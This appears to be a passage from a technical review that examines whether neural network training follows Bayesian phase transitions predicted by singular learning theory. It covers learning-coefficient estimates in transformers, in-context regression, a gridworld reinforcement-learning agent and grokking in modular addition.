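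Lavie and colleagues integrated the network's weights out of the posterior to get a distribution over attention patterns, which they reduced to two numbers. One measures how evenly the network attends to all positions, and the other measures how strongly it attends to the previous position. Their control parameter is P, the number of training sequences. They made predictions for two versions of the network, with sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five.

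In softmax attention, the usual kind, the weights at each position are positive and add up to one. The network attends evenly by default, and the posterior has two minima, one near even attention and one near copying. Near P = 300 the minima are equally deep, and the most probable pattern jumps from the first to the second in a first-order transition. For long sequences of length ℓ, the critical P grows like ℓ (log ℓ)².

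With linear attention, which omits the softmax, reversing the sign of both numbers leaves the posterior unchanged. Below about 23 sequences, both numbers are zero and the network's output does not depend on the context. Above that, the strength of even attention grows continuously from zero, which is a second-order transition. Copying takes over gradually from about 320 sequences, but this is not a phase transition because the sign symmetry was already broken at about 23.

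To test the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 values of P between 1 and 800. They first trained each network in the ordinary way, with Adam for up to 2,000 epochs, and then continued with Langevin updates. The attention patterns closely matched the predictions at both stages, including the sudden drop in loss near P = 300 for softmax attention and the gradual one for linear attention.

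This is nearly the experiment missing from the comparison of finished networks, with many networks trained on either side of a known Bayesian transition. The end state of training switched where the posterior did. However, the Langevin runs started from the solutions Adam had found, so a short run would agree with Adam even if the posterior favoured another pattern. Their agreement therefore adds less independent support than it suggests. Adam runs that missed the global minimum were excluded, but this affected only linear attention, since every run with softmax attention reached it.

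The agreement also has a simpler explanation than a resemblance between SGD and Bayesian sampling. In the small-noise regime of their theory, the posterior concentrates on its most probable pattern, and Lavie and colleagues drop the free-energy term that depends on the volume around that pattern. The remaining terms are the summed training loss and the weight-decay penalty, which gradient descent with weight decay also minimises. Copying requires larger attention scores than attending evenly does, so it becomes the better choice once there are enough sequences for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the larger penalty. In the crossing condition, this transition balances n ΔL against the prior's part of Δc, and does not involve Δλ log n. The experiment therefore shows that Adam found the best solution of a regularised problem, but it does not test the trade-off between loss and λ.

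Each value of P also required separate training runs, so the jump at P = 300 is a difference between networks trained on different amounts of data. In language models, by contrast, induction heads appear abruptly within a single run. The paper includes the paths of individual runs but notes that they do not follow the slope of the posterior over attention patterns, because training changes the pattern only through the weights.

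Finally, the values of P may be too widely spaced to reveal a hard phase. In the perceptron with weights of +1 and −1, GAMP needs about 20 per cent more data than the posterior. If Adam needed the same proportion of extra data here, softmax networks would start to copy at about 360 sequences instead of 300, and Lavie and colleagues trained no networks on between 300 and 400 sequences.

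## Measurements of complexity during training runs

Lavie and colleagues could calculate where the posterior of their attention network switches, but nobody can do this for an ordinary transformer. Most of the evidence from larger networks therefore comes from estimates of λ at many points in training. Researchers save copies of a network (checkpoints) at these points, estimate λ for each one by SGLD, and compare the estimates with the loss and the network's behaviour.

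### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. In this task, each sequence has its own hidden vector t and consists of pairs (x, y), where y = t·x plus noise. The network has to infer t from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

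They plotted the estimate of λ against the logarithm of training time, smoothed the curve, and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope was close to zero. Then they looked for changes inside the networks during each stage. They predicted that something would change in every stage, but identified the changes afterwards, partly with measures from earlier studies of the same kind of language model.

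| Stage | Training steps | What formed | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Prediction from the current token alone | rises |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Use of position, common sequences of three or four tokens | rises |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token | falls |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which complete the circuit | rises |
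| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | The same prediction, zero, whatever the context | rises |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Inference of t from the context | rises |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights in the last normalisation layer go to zero | falls |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse in earlier layers | falls |

Each network also had a fifth stage, in which no significant change was found. The boundaries depend on the smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the threshold for "close to zero". Even so, the stages in the table appeared in all five training runs of each network, each run with different starting weights and data order. Two standard measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, showed only one of the four boundaries in the regression network.

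The three stages with falling λ are a problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. In the third and fourth regression stages, the network kept improving on typical sequences while λ fell. By the crossing condition, a move to lower loss and lower λ has a Bayesian antecedent only if the constant term rises. Under a normal prior centred on zero, weights that shrink to zero lower the constant, which rules out an antecedent unless other weights grow enough to compensate.

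However, these stages look more like the slow drift toward simpler solutions at nearly constant loss than like phase transitions. They last 86,000 and 194,000 steps, and the collapse leaves the output insensitive to many parameters. Hoogland and colleagues write that no current theory of how networks develop accounts for the falls in λ, but they point out that lower λ at equal loss would lower the free energy.

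In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, George Wang and colleagues (2025) measured individual parts of transformers. They varied only some of the weights during sampling, such as those of one attention head, which let them follow the heads as they took on different roles during training. These refined coefficients show where in the network a change occurs, but they do not add up to the λ in the free energy formula. For the loss w₁²w₂², for example, each parameter on its own has λ = 0 at the origin, because the loss stays at zero when only one of them moves, but the two together have λ = 1/2.

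### A general solution that gives way to memorisation

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the trade-off between loss and λ to explain why some networks find a solution and then abandon it. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on in-context linear regression, but drew the hidden vector t from a fixed list of M vectors, or tasks. They varied M from 1 to 32,768 and also trained a network on unlimited tasks.

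A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can memorise the list of M vectors and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far. This solution has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but it fails on vectors that are not on the list. Or it can use ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the estimate of t small and works for any t. As M grows, the loss of ridge regression approaches that of memorising.

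Networks with M up to 128 ended close to the memorising solution, and those with M of 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. For M from 16 to 128, the loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose. The rise began after about 2,600 steps for M = 16 and 14,700 steps for M = 128.

The explanation applies the crossing condition to the memorising solution and ridge regression. With few tasks, the memorising solution has both lower loss and lower λ, so training should go straight to it. With an intermediate number of tasks, the memorising solution has lower loss but higher λ, so training should approach ridge regression first and switch later. With many tasks, the memorising solution lowers the loss so little that the switch would need an enormous sample, so training should stay at ridge regression.

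Most of this explanation was written to fit known facts. Panwar and colleagues had already reported the temporary approach to ridge regression in 2024, and Raventós and colleagues had reported the final split between low and high M in 2023. The loss gap was also expected to shrink as M grows, since the memorising prediction converges to the ridge prediction by definition. The claim that could have failed was that the memorising solution's λ starts below that of ridge regression and rises above it as M grows. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the fully trained networks and found that the two values cross at about the M at which the detour through ridge regression begins. This is the best evidence in the paper for the Bayesian account.

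Above M = 32, the estimated λ of the memorising networks stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. The explanation can still hold, because the critical sample size grows with M if the loss gap shrinks while the gap in λ stays constant. A more serious problem is that they took λ for ridge regression from networks trained on very many tasks. Since λ depends on the data distribution, ridge regression may have a different λ on the data for M = 64, where the two solutions compete.

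The explanation also requires something in training to correspond to the sample size n. Every step used 1,024 new sequences, so the network with M = 128 had been trained on about 15 million by the time it moved away from ridge regression. If n is the number of sequences used, it was growing. But Carroll and colleagues also raised the learning rate steadily over the first 50,000 steps. In the theory of SGD's stationary distribution, a higher learning rate means a smaller effective sample size, so by that measure n was falling when the network moved to the more complex solution. (They trained with Adam, to which that theory applies only loosely.) The explanation therefore works only if n is the number of examples used, and no theory of SGD's stationary distribution justifies that choice.

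The Bayesian account does not match training at high M. For every finite M, the posterior should come to favour the memorising solution over ridge regression at some n, provided that the network can represent the memorising solution accurately enough. But no network trained with M of 362 or more moved away from ridge regression within 150,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons: too small a network, too little training, a loss of flexibility late in training, and a real difference between training and Bayesian learning. They do not decide between these. Like the missing 6-gon, the switch to memorising may be a Bayesian transition that training does not make.

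Within single runs, the estimated λ rose sharply for some of the smaller intermediate values of M at about the time the network moved away from ridge regression, as the explanation requires. For larger M the rise was weak or absent, possibly because a general fall in λ late in training obscured it.

### Policies in a gridworld

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves a theorem about a posterior and reports an experiment with trained agents. A policy has no likelihood in the usual sense, so the paper defines a generalised posterior with density proportional to φ(w) exp(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) estimates the regret of policy w from n past trajectories. Earlier versions of the policy produced these trajectories, so each one is weighted by how much more likely it is under w than under the version that produced it. The paper proves that, in a small neighbourhood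 of a minimum w₀ of the regret, the free energy is nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n to leading order, as in Watanabe's formula.

The theorem assumes that no trajectory's return exceeds the best expected return from its starting position, which holds when actions have deterministic outcomes. For policies that are only local minima of the regret, which are the ones that matter for plateaus, the theorem also requires a condition on the variance that must be checked separately. The experiment departs from the theorem because the network chooses actions through a softmax. This gives every action a positive probability, so no finite weights produce a fully deterministic policy.

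In the experiment, a mouse moves on an 11 × 11 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount γ for every step after the first. The cheese lies in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and otherwise in a random cell. The agent is a convolutional network trained by REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Training moved through plateaus that correspond to recognisable policies. The table gives the regret of each ideal policy for α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, calculated here from the rules of the game. It also gives the paper's estimates of λ from 25 networks trained at these settings.

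| Phase | Policy | Regret | Mean λ estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability | 0.51 | 28 (6) |
| 2b | Go to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 0.37 | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Take a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 329 (85) |

Before presenting the experiment, the paper predicted that regret would plateau and that λ would rise at each drop in regret, and both occurred. Earlier work had already found stages in deep reinforcement learning, so the rise in λ is the newer prediction. The theory did not predict which policies would appear, and the paper identified them from many training runs. It also chose the settings for the λ estimates to maximize the number of runs with two transitions. In every run, λ also fell gradually during phase 3 while the policy hardly changed, which resembles the drift toward simpler parameters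 at constant loss.

The paper does not apply the stricter test used above for the polygon sequences, but its regrets make that test possible. If the constants are equal, the posterior passes through phase 2b only if the step out of that phase adds more λ per unit of regret removed than the step into it. The estimates give about 700 for the step from phase 1 to phase 2b and 540 for the step from phase 2b to phase 3, so by the formula the posterior would skip phase 2b and move straight from phase 1 to phase 3 at about n = 5,000. The networks, however, stayed in phase 2b for a long time. The formula would give the observed order if the λ of phase 2b were below about 110 instead of 126, and the spread between networks is too large to rule this out.

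Even the figure of 5,000 depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves λ and the ranking of policies unchanged, but it multiplies the exponent of the generalised posterior by ten and lowers the critical size to about 340. In supervised learning the loss is a log probability, which fixes the scale, but reinforcement learning has no such fixed scale, so only comparisons that use the same rewards can test the formula.

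One such comparison is how the timing of the transitions depends on α and γ. The paper fitted the number of steps before a network moved from phase 1 to phase 2b with the formula

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1h, where h = 1/(1 − γ).

The fit is close, with errors of at most 9.1 per cent, but its three coefficients were estimated from the data, not derived from the theory. The fit also conflicts with the free energy formula on the effect of α. At γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the regret gap between the two phases from 0.116 to 0.151. The posterior should then leave phase 1 at a smaller n, assuming that λ does not change with α. The fitted formula instead gives a later exit for the networks, after 1,056 steps rather than 850.

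Raising γ delays the transition, as predicted, but by much more than expected. At α = 0.5, increasing γ from 0.98 to 0.99 narrows the regret gap by about 7 per cent, which should delay the transition slightly, but the fitted transition time rises by 82 per cent, from 919 steps to 1,674.

The formula is better at explaining which phases occur. As α or γ increases, the step from phase 1 to phase 2b reduces regret less relative to the step from phase 2b to phase 3, so phase 2b should be easier to skip. Networks trained with α of 0.6 or 0.7 and γ = 0.99 did skip it, as did some with α = 0.7 and γ = 0.98. The experiment thus supports the general trade-off between regret and complexity, but not the use of the critical sample size to predict when a training run will change phase.

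### What the estimator returns at a checkpoint

All three studies estimated λ at points where it may have no definition, since most checkpoints are not local minima. The estimator, nβ times the average rise in loss around the checkpoint, still returns a number. Suppose that the sampler slides from the checkpoint into a nearby minimum whose loss is lower by δ. The samples then have an average loss of λ/(nβ) above that minimum, so the estimate is

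λ̂ ≈ λ − nβδ.

The error that produced the negative estimates in the toy model of superposition also complicates the evidence that λ rises when the loss drops. If the sampler can reach lower loss from a plateau, δ is positive and the estimate is too low. After the drop, δ is close to zero and the error disappears, so the estimate would rise even if both points had the same λ. In the gridworld experiment, where nβ was 1,000, if the sampler could reach a regret only 0.03 lower, the estimate would fall by 30, about the whole estimate for phase 1.

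Researchers limit this error with a strong pull γ toward the checkpoint (not the discount γ of the gridworld). Hoogland and colleagues chose the pull to be as weak as possible without letting the sampler escape to better minima, and report stable estimates throughout training. But the pull introduces a bias of its own. A direction in which the loss has curvature a contributes 1/2 to the true λ, however small a is, as long as it is positive. To the estimate it contributes

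½ · nβa / (nβa + γ),

which is close to zero when a is much smaller than γ/(nβ). In practice the estimate therefore counts directions with curvature above a threshold that the researchers choose. The published settings put this threshold at 0.2 in the gridworld experiment and at about 0.0003 in that of Carroll and colleagues, so the values of λ from the two studies are not comparable. Changes within one study are more meaningful because its settings stay fixed, but they can reflect changes in curvature as well as in degeneracy.

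The inverse temperature β also departs from the theory, which sets it to 1/log n. Carroll and colleagues trained on 153.6 million sequences, which would give an nβ of about 8 million, but they used 30. Hoogland and colleagues used about 22 for the language model. They explain that a large nβ forces the sampler to take tiny steps, so it needs much longer chains to explore the neighbourhood. At the lower values, the estimates describe the landscape at the resolution of a few dozen examples, so a solution that looks simple can be complex at the sample size that determines a Bayesian transition.

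In the gridworld estimates, the samples can be far from the trained policy. With nβ = 1,000, a λ estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies had on average 0.33 more regret than the trained one, where the best possible average return is about 0.86. Samples around a nearly optimal policy thus performed almost as badly as the earlier phase 2b policy, whose regret is 0.37. The volume law describes the loss very close to a minimum, and it is doubtful that it still holds this far away.

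Carroll and colleagues checked whether their chains had converged by comparing early and late samples at 25 checkpoints. The averages differed by less than 1 per cent at 16 checkpoints and by less than 2 per cent at 22. The least converged chains were mainly at the final checkpoints with low M. Much of the argument about memorisation depends on the rising λ of these networks.

The estimator has passed stricter tests on deep linear networks, where the exact value of λ is known. Both Lau and colleagues and *From Global to Local* use these networks as benchmarks, and Lau and colleagues recovered the true value at constructed minima and at parameters that SGD had found. These benchmarks confirm that the sampler works near the solutions of linear networks, but not that its estimates are right in the middle of a transition, where there is no true value to compare them with. In the toy model of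 superposition, which is nonlinear, the estimates were too high even at known minima.

Hoogland and colleagues consider it an open problem why the estimates look sensible away from minima. They speculate that the estimator may be measuring the λ of some function other than the population loss, one with a critical point at the current parameters. Until someone identifies that function, the estimates along a training path have no proven connection to the free energy formula.

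### What a curve of λ can establish

Without these errors, a researcher would have the exact λ at every checkpoint, which would describe the shape of the loss around the points that SGD reached. The loss and λ are two of the three quantities in the free energy of each phase on the path. With them, the researcher could check whether the crossing condition has a solution for two successive plateaus, as Chen and colleagues did for their polygons. The third quantity, the constant, would remain unknown, and it can shift the critical size considerably.

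The λ curve would cover only the phases that SGD visited. In the toy model, for example, the run that ended at the 5⁺-gon never reached the 6-gon, where most of the posterior lay. Its λ curve would look just like one from a run that followed the bulk of the posterior, so the curve cannot show that the posterior's mass moved from one region to another at any n.

A rising λ does not distinguish the Bayesian account from its competitors, since any network that starts out ignoring its input has to become more complex to use it. The informative observations are those in which λ and the loss could have moved together. Hoogland and colleagues observed stages in which they did, and the simple form of the Bayesian account did not predict this.

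A direct test needs either the free energies of competing phases at the same n or a posterior sampler that can reach all of the phases. Among the transformer studies, Carroll and colleagues came closest, because they compared the λ of two rival solutions instead of following one run. But their comparison leaves out the constant terms of the free energies and does not use the same data distribution for both solutions.

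*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* gives the current defence of measuring λ along training paths. It places a normal prior centred on each checkpoint and treats the checkpoint's neighbourhood as an internal model, the theory's name for a region where the posterior concentrates. It cites as support tests in which samplers recovered known local geometry, and a series of studies, including those of Hoogland and George Wang, in which the local measurements matched other observations of trained networks.

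The paper also trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16 × 16 grids of occupied and empty sites in which a connected path runs from bottom to top. The probability h that a site is occupied varied across grids from 0.35 to 0.6. At checkpoints, the paper measured how the average loss in the local posterior responds to a small change in h, focusing on the sites that had to be occupied for a path to exist. The measurements suggested that networks learn about paths more easily from grids with low h. New networks trained to test this prediction did learn faster when most of their grids had low h, and more slowly when most had high h.

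This is stronger evidence than a match found after the fact, because the local posterior predicted what would happen when the training data changed. It supports using the local posterior to study a network that SGD has already produced, but not the claim that SGD moves to the regions where the posterior would concentrate. The researchers centre the prior on the point SGD has reached, so the calculation leaves out how much of the full posterior lies near that point, which determines whether a Bayesian transition takes place.

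## Grokking, a transition between solutions that fit the training data equally well

Grokking is delayed generalisation. A network fits its training examples early, performs no better than chance on unseen examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly becomes accurate on those too, without any new data. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022, in small networks trained on arithmetic tables. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay as the time a network takes to fit the test set divided by the time it takes to fit the training set.

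The standard task is modular addition, in which a network is given two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses p = 97, which gives 9,409 possible pairs, and trains on 1,882 of them. A network can store the training answers as a lookup table, or it can learn the rule, in which the numbers lie on a circle and adding means moving around it. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but only the rule gives the right answers for the other 7,527.

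Grokking is a hard case for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. In the toy model of superposition, every training transition lowered the loss, and its antecedent was a crossing at which the posterior began to favor a more complex solution as the number of samples n grew. In grokking, the data set stays the same, the training loss is already near zero when the change happens, and many researchers believe that the late solution is simpler. A growing n therefore cannot drive the change.

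### Free energy at equal training loss

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, compare the free energies of a memorising solution M and a generalising solution G. Since both have nearly zero training loss, the terms in nL cancel and leave

F_G − F_M ≈ (λ_G − λ_M) log n + (c_G − c_M).

If G has the lower λ, the posterior favours it once n is large enough. With 1,120 training pairs and equal constants, a λ lower by 10 makes G about 10³⁰ times as probable as M. By the crossing condition, the transition from M to G has a Bayesian antecedent only if G also has the higher constant, and nobody has calculated the constants.

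The formula needs reinterpreting for grokking. A memorising network has a high population loss because it fails on unseen pairs, so it cannot be the centre of a phase as Chen and colleagues define it. Cullen and colleagues instead study the loss on a fixed training set, which makes sense if one treats the training pairs as the whole data source. But n is then no longer the number of different pairs, and only sets how heavily the loss counts, like an inverse temperature.

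The number of different pairs has an effect of its own. *How to explain grokking* (2024) argues that the entropy (log volume) of the region where training starts to wander after fitting the data falls linearly with the size of the training set. Suppose that a network that hasn't learned the rule gets any one pair right with probability 1/53. Memorising k pairs then adds k log 53, or about 4k, to the free energy, while learning the rule adds the same amount for any number of pairs. If that amount is 2,000, the rule has the lower free energy above about 500 pairs. This would be a Bayesian transition from memorising to generalising, although it balances a term linear in the number of pairs against a fixed one, rather than loss against λ log n.

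Experiments find a threshold in the amount of data. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, located the boundary between generalising and memorising solutions for modular addition with p = 23, 71 and 127. If the posterior switches near the same boundary, a network that groks has more training pairs than the threshold, and the posterior has favoured the generalising solution since the first training step. The delay is then the time training takes to reach the solution that was already more probable. As with barrier crossing, the free energies of the two solutions do not determine that time.

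### λ for memorising and generalising networks

Cullen and colleagues calculated λ for a network with one hidden layer of K units that square their input. It receives 2p numbers, which mark a and b, and returns p numbers, one for each possible answer. They describe the early, memorising stage by freezing the first layer at its random starting weights and fitting only the output weights. In this case λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. For the late, generalising solution they get

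λ = ½K(3p − 1).

Each hidden unit has 3p weights. Changing them in one direction, by scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weights down to compensate, leaves the network's output unchanged. Each of the other 3p − 1 directions adds ½ to the learning coefficient.

These formulas do not support the claim that the generalising solution has the lower λ. For the paper's baseline of p = 53 and K = 1,024, they put the memorising λ between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the generalising λ at 80,896. Cullen and colleagues note that the generalising λ would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct hidden units. It would fall below the upper bound for memorising only if the network effectively used at most 343 of the 1,024 units, and below the lower bound only if it used at most 35.

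The comparison is also uneven because the memorising value leaves out the first layer, which holds two thirds of the weights. The generalising value is too high for this task. The loss depends on the weights only through 53 outputs for each of 2,809 pairs, or 148,877 numbers, so at most 148,877 independent directions can affect it to second order. The formula counts 161,792 because it assumes the inputs can distinguish all the quadratic functions the network can represent.

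In their experiments, the final estimate of λ was proportional to both p and K, as the formula for the late solution predicts. But the upper bound on λ for the memorising solution, ½pK, is also proportional to both, so this test cannot distinguish the two solutions.

The estimates of λ made during training are better evidence. Cullen and colleagues trained on 40 per cent of the pairs and averaged over 100 random seeds. The estimated λ rose and then fell, while the training accuracy did not change and the validation accuracy rose sharply. The sampler used only training data, so the fall in λ reflected a change that was not visible in the training accuracy. Falls in λ during transformer training were not accompanied by such a clear change in behaviour.

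A simpler measure, the trace of the Hessian (total curvature), also peaked before generalisation and fell during it. Afterwards, λ kept falling while the trace rose. The absolute values of λ mean little because they varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, so Cullen and colleagues kept these settings fixed and compared only relative values. With their settings (nβ = 30 and a pull of 5 toward the checkpoint), directions with curvature well below 0.17 have little effect on the estimate of λ. The curves thus show that the loss became flatter around the network as it generalised, which is consistent with their account but does not confirm the calculated values.

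Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, had made similar estimates during a two-day hackathon. Vaintrob later said in summary that the estimate tracks the description length of the algorithm a network has learned, in both generalising and memorising networks. But one reader of the post pointed out that the test loss turned downward after the fifth checkpoint, and nothing in the curve of λ marked this change. The curve did become steeper, but the fall in training loss could explain that. Other measures of complexity may work as well as λ. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) explains grokking with a measure based on how far one can compress the network, and argues that the size of the weights is not an adequate substitute.

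Cullen and colleagues use λ to determine which solution has the higher posterior probability. They attribute the timing of grokking to the optimiser's dynamics and give no formula for it.

### Grokking as a first-order transition in the posterior

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) give a rival account that is also Bayesian but does not use λ. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, they treat grokking as a change in the equilibrium distribution, driven by the number of samples, the noise or the network's width. They train with Langevin dynamics and weight decay, so this distribution is a posterior with a normal prior and noise variance σ².

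In their first model, the target is a linear function of the input plus a smaller cubic part, both along the same hidden direction. When the network, the input and the data set are all large, the hidden units behave like independent draws from one distribution. What matters for each unit is its overlap Φ with the hidden direction, and the probability of Φ is proportional to exp(−d·S(Φ)), where d is the input dimension and S is an explicit function. The shape of S depends on

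u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN),

where N is the number of hidden units and σ_a² sets the prior variance of the output weights. Below u ≈ 30.2, the lowest point of S is at Φ = 0, where units ignore the direction. At that value, two other minima, near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become equally deep.

Only some of the units align with the hidden direction at first, because their alignment shrinks the remaining error and with it the advantage of aligning. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour condensing into droplets. Over a range of u, the minima stay equally deep and the distribution is a mixture of aligned and unaligned units. Beyond that range, practically every unit is aligned.

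The test used ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes, the smallest with N = 700, d = 150 and n = 3,000. For the smallest size, u reaches 30.2 at σ² = 0.18. The networks began to learn the cubic part at about this noise level, and the change became sharper as the networks grew. Because u depends on n and σ² only through n/σ², the same transition would occur at σ² = 0.36 with 6,000 samples. The posterior therefore has a critical sample size, and Langevin training reproduces it.

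The evidence for modular addition is weaker. Rubin and colleagues solved their equations numerically for p = 401 and found that the mixed phase begins at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at 0.175, while the error falls by 30 per cent. But the training set contains every possible pair, leaving none for testing. The approximation behind both models also replaces sums over the training data with integrals, which, as they acknowledge, removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory therefore predicts when the network starts to use the right features, but it does not explain the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. They also added an unusual penalty on the weights to make the equations solvable, and they compared the result with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov instead of running Langevin dynamics on this task.

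### Vaintrob's objection

Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, uses modular addition to argue that singular learning theory is only one of several possible theories of the posterior. He accepts Watanabe's theorem and agrees that Bayesian learning, or a tempered version of it, is a reasonable model of training. His objection is that, in networks with very many parameters, the theorem's errors at finite sample size n could be exponentially large in some power of the number of parameters.

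Vaintrob also argues that the degeneracy has to be exact. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w², where the small second term comes from some imperfection in how the network represents the rule. Strictly, λ is then 1/2 instead of 1/4, but the posterior behaves as if λ were 1/4 until n reaches about a million. The theorem's exact value is therefore useless at ordinary sample sizes, although the degenerate model w⁴, which is slightly wrong, describes the posterior well there. Vaintrob concedes that such worst-case arguments are weak by themselves, so he turns to cases in which he thinks no degenerate model works.

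The first is modular addition with squared error. Vaintrob cites a mean-field analysis in which, to leading order, the network draws each hidden unit's input weights at random from one fixed distribution. With enough units, the random errors average out and the outputs are approximately right. The free energy is then roughly the number of units times a constant, found by numerically integrating over the distribution. No single point of parameter space dominates, and the constant need not be rational, whereas λ always is. Vaintrob says that experiments with Langevin training confirm these predictions, and that they hold, in an idealised setting, for any n smaller than an exponential of the number of units.

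His second case is a linear network that approximates a matrix by a product of two others. Singular learning theory gives the free energy if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and a clear gap separates the rest from zero. In trained networks, most singular values instead shrink without a gap, following a power law of roughly i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th largest. Vaintrob says that setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong power of n, but his post leaves out the calculation.

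He regards the estimate of λ as a kind of heat capacity, which describes how the average loss responds to temperature in any thermodynamic system, degenerate or not. On this view, the curves of Cullen and colleagues contain information about the posterior near the trained network, but the free energy formula need not explain them.

Cullen and colleagues do not discuss this argument, but in their theorem λ for the late solution is also a fixed amount per hidden unit, 79 at p = 53. Both accounts therefore have the free energy proportional to the width, but they differ on how it depends on n. If the formula of singular learning theory applies, the SGLD estimate should level off at λ as nβ grows, and Vaintrob says that it does not in the regimes of interest. Cullen and colleagues describe a way to extrapolate from several temperatures, but their training curves use only one. Measuring the SGLD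 estimate for a grokked network over a wide range of nβ would directly test which account is right.

### Whether training follows the posterior

Even a correct theory of the posterior might not describe ordinary training. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that generalising states fill a much larger volume than memorising ones and that the volume does not narrow between the two. Runs with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, nevertheless stayed among the memorising states for a long time. Zhang and colleagues compare this with glass, which relaxes toward equilibrium very slowly. The posterior would then be a good guide to where these runs end, but not to how long they take.

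Several theories attribute the timing of grokking to noise. *How to explain grokking* describes the delay as a random walk through parameters with zero training error, from a narrow region to a wide valley. A random walk needs about L² steps to cover a distance that directed motion covers in L, so if memorisation takes 10³ steps, generalisation should take about 10⁶. This roughly agrees with the simulations the paper cites. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead describes the network as escaping over a barrier. The logarithm of the escape time is proportional to B/η, the batch size divided by the learning rate, so doubling the batch size would roughly square the escape time. The paper tested this in a minimal model and proposes it as a prediction for the usual grokking tasks.

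*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) comes closest to deriving when grokking happens from the free energy of singular learning theory. It proposes that the time to grok is exponential in the change in free energy between the two states, and analyses the 168 runs in which grokking occurred, about a third of the total. But escape times depend on the barrier between the states, so the hypothesis could hold only if the barrier and the change in free energy happened to vary together.

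Networks also grok without minibatch noise, as in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, which trains on the full data set at every step. This is a difficulty for all explanations based on that noise. To support their Bayesian reading, Cullen and colleagues assume that SGD samples a tempered posterior, with noise that varies slowly and can be treated as equal in every direction. This assumption is least plausible on the memorising plateau, where minibatch noise nearly vanishes, so the agreement Rubin and colleagues found with Langevin dynamics does not automatically extend to SGD.

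Weight decay can move a network along the plateau without noise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* cites earlier work that found weight decay necessary for transformers trained with AdamW on this task. If the network leaves the memorising solution because the rule needs smaller weights, the transition resembles the one in the attention network of Lavie and colleagues, and λ need not be involved.

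The delay also depends on choices that leave the posterior unchanged. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) multiplied the initial weights by a constant and kept the data, architecture and regularisation the same. Modular addition networks learned steadily when the constant was small and began to grok when it reached about 0.4. If weight decay is treated as the prior, the posterior is the same for every value of the constant. The need for a larger fraction of training pairs to avoid the delay is less informative, because changing that fraction also changes the posterior.

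The learning rate can affect both the delay before a network generalises and the solution it reaches. Cullen and colleagues found that the average gap between training and validation accuracy shrank as the learning rate rose, and so did the peak of λ. They suggest, as an interpretation, that high learning rates steer training away from complex regions. But a higher learning rate would shorten the delay anyway, since the network covers the same path in fewer epochs. Tian's result is harder to explain by speed. With p = 127 and 20 per cent of the pairs for training, Adam found the generalising solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, and a memorising one at 0.005. Tian attributes this to small steps keeping the run within the basin of the generalising solution.

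The learning rule can also change which generalising solution a network finds. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with different rules for assigning credit to hidden units. The rule determined whether a network grokked and how many units carried the periodic computation, which ranged from a small group to nearly all of them. That number varied little between random seeds. λ is proportional to the number of units in use under the formula of Cullen and colleagues, so the learning rule largely determines the λ of the final network. If all of these rules sampled the same posterior, the number of units would not depend on the rule.

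*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the delay as a difference in speed between memorisation and generalisation, without using a posterior. It measures how long a network takes to memorise random labels with the same information content as the training set, and how long it takes to generalise on modular division. Both times depend on the size of the network, the prime p and the training settings. A long delay means that memorisation finishes well before generalisation, which can happen whichever solution has the lower free energy.
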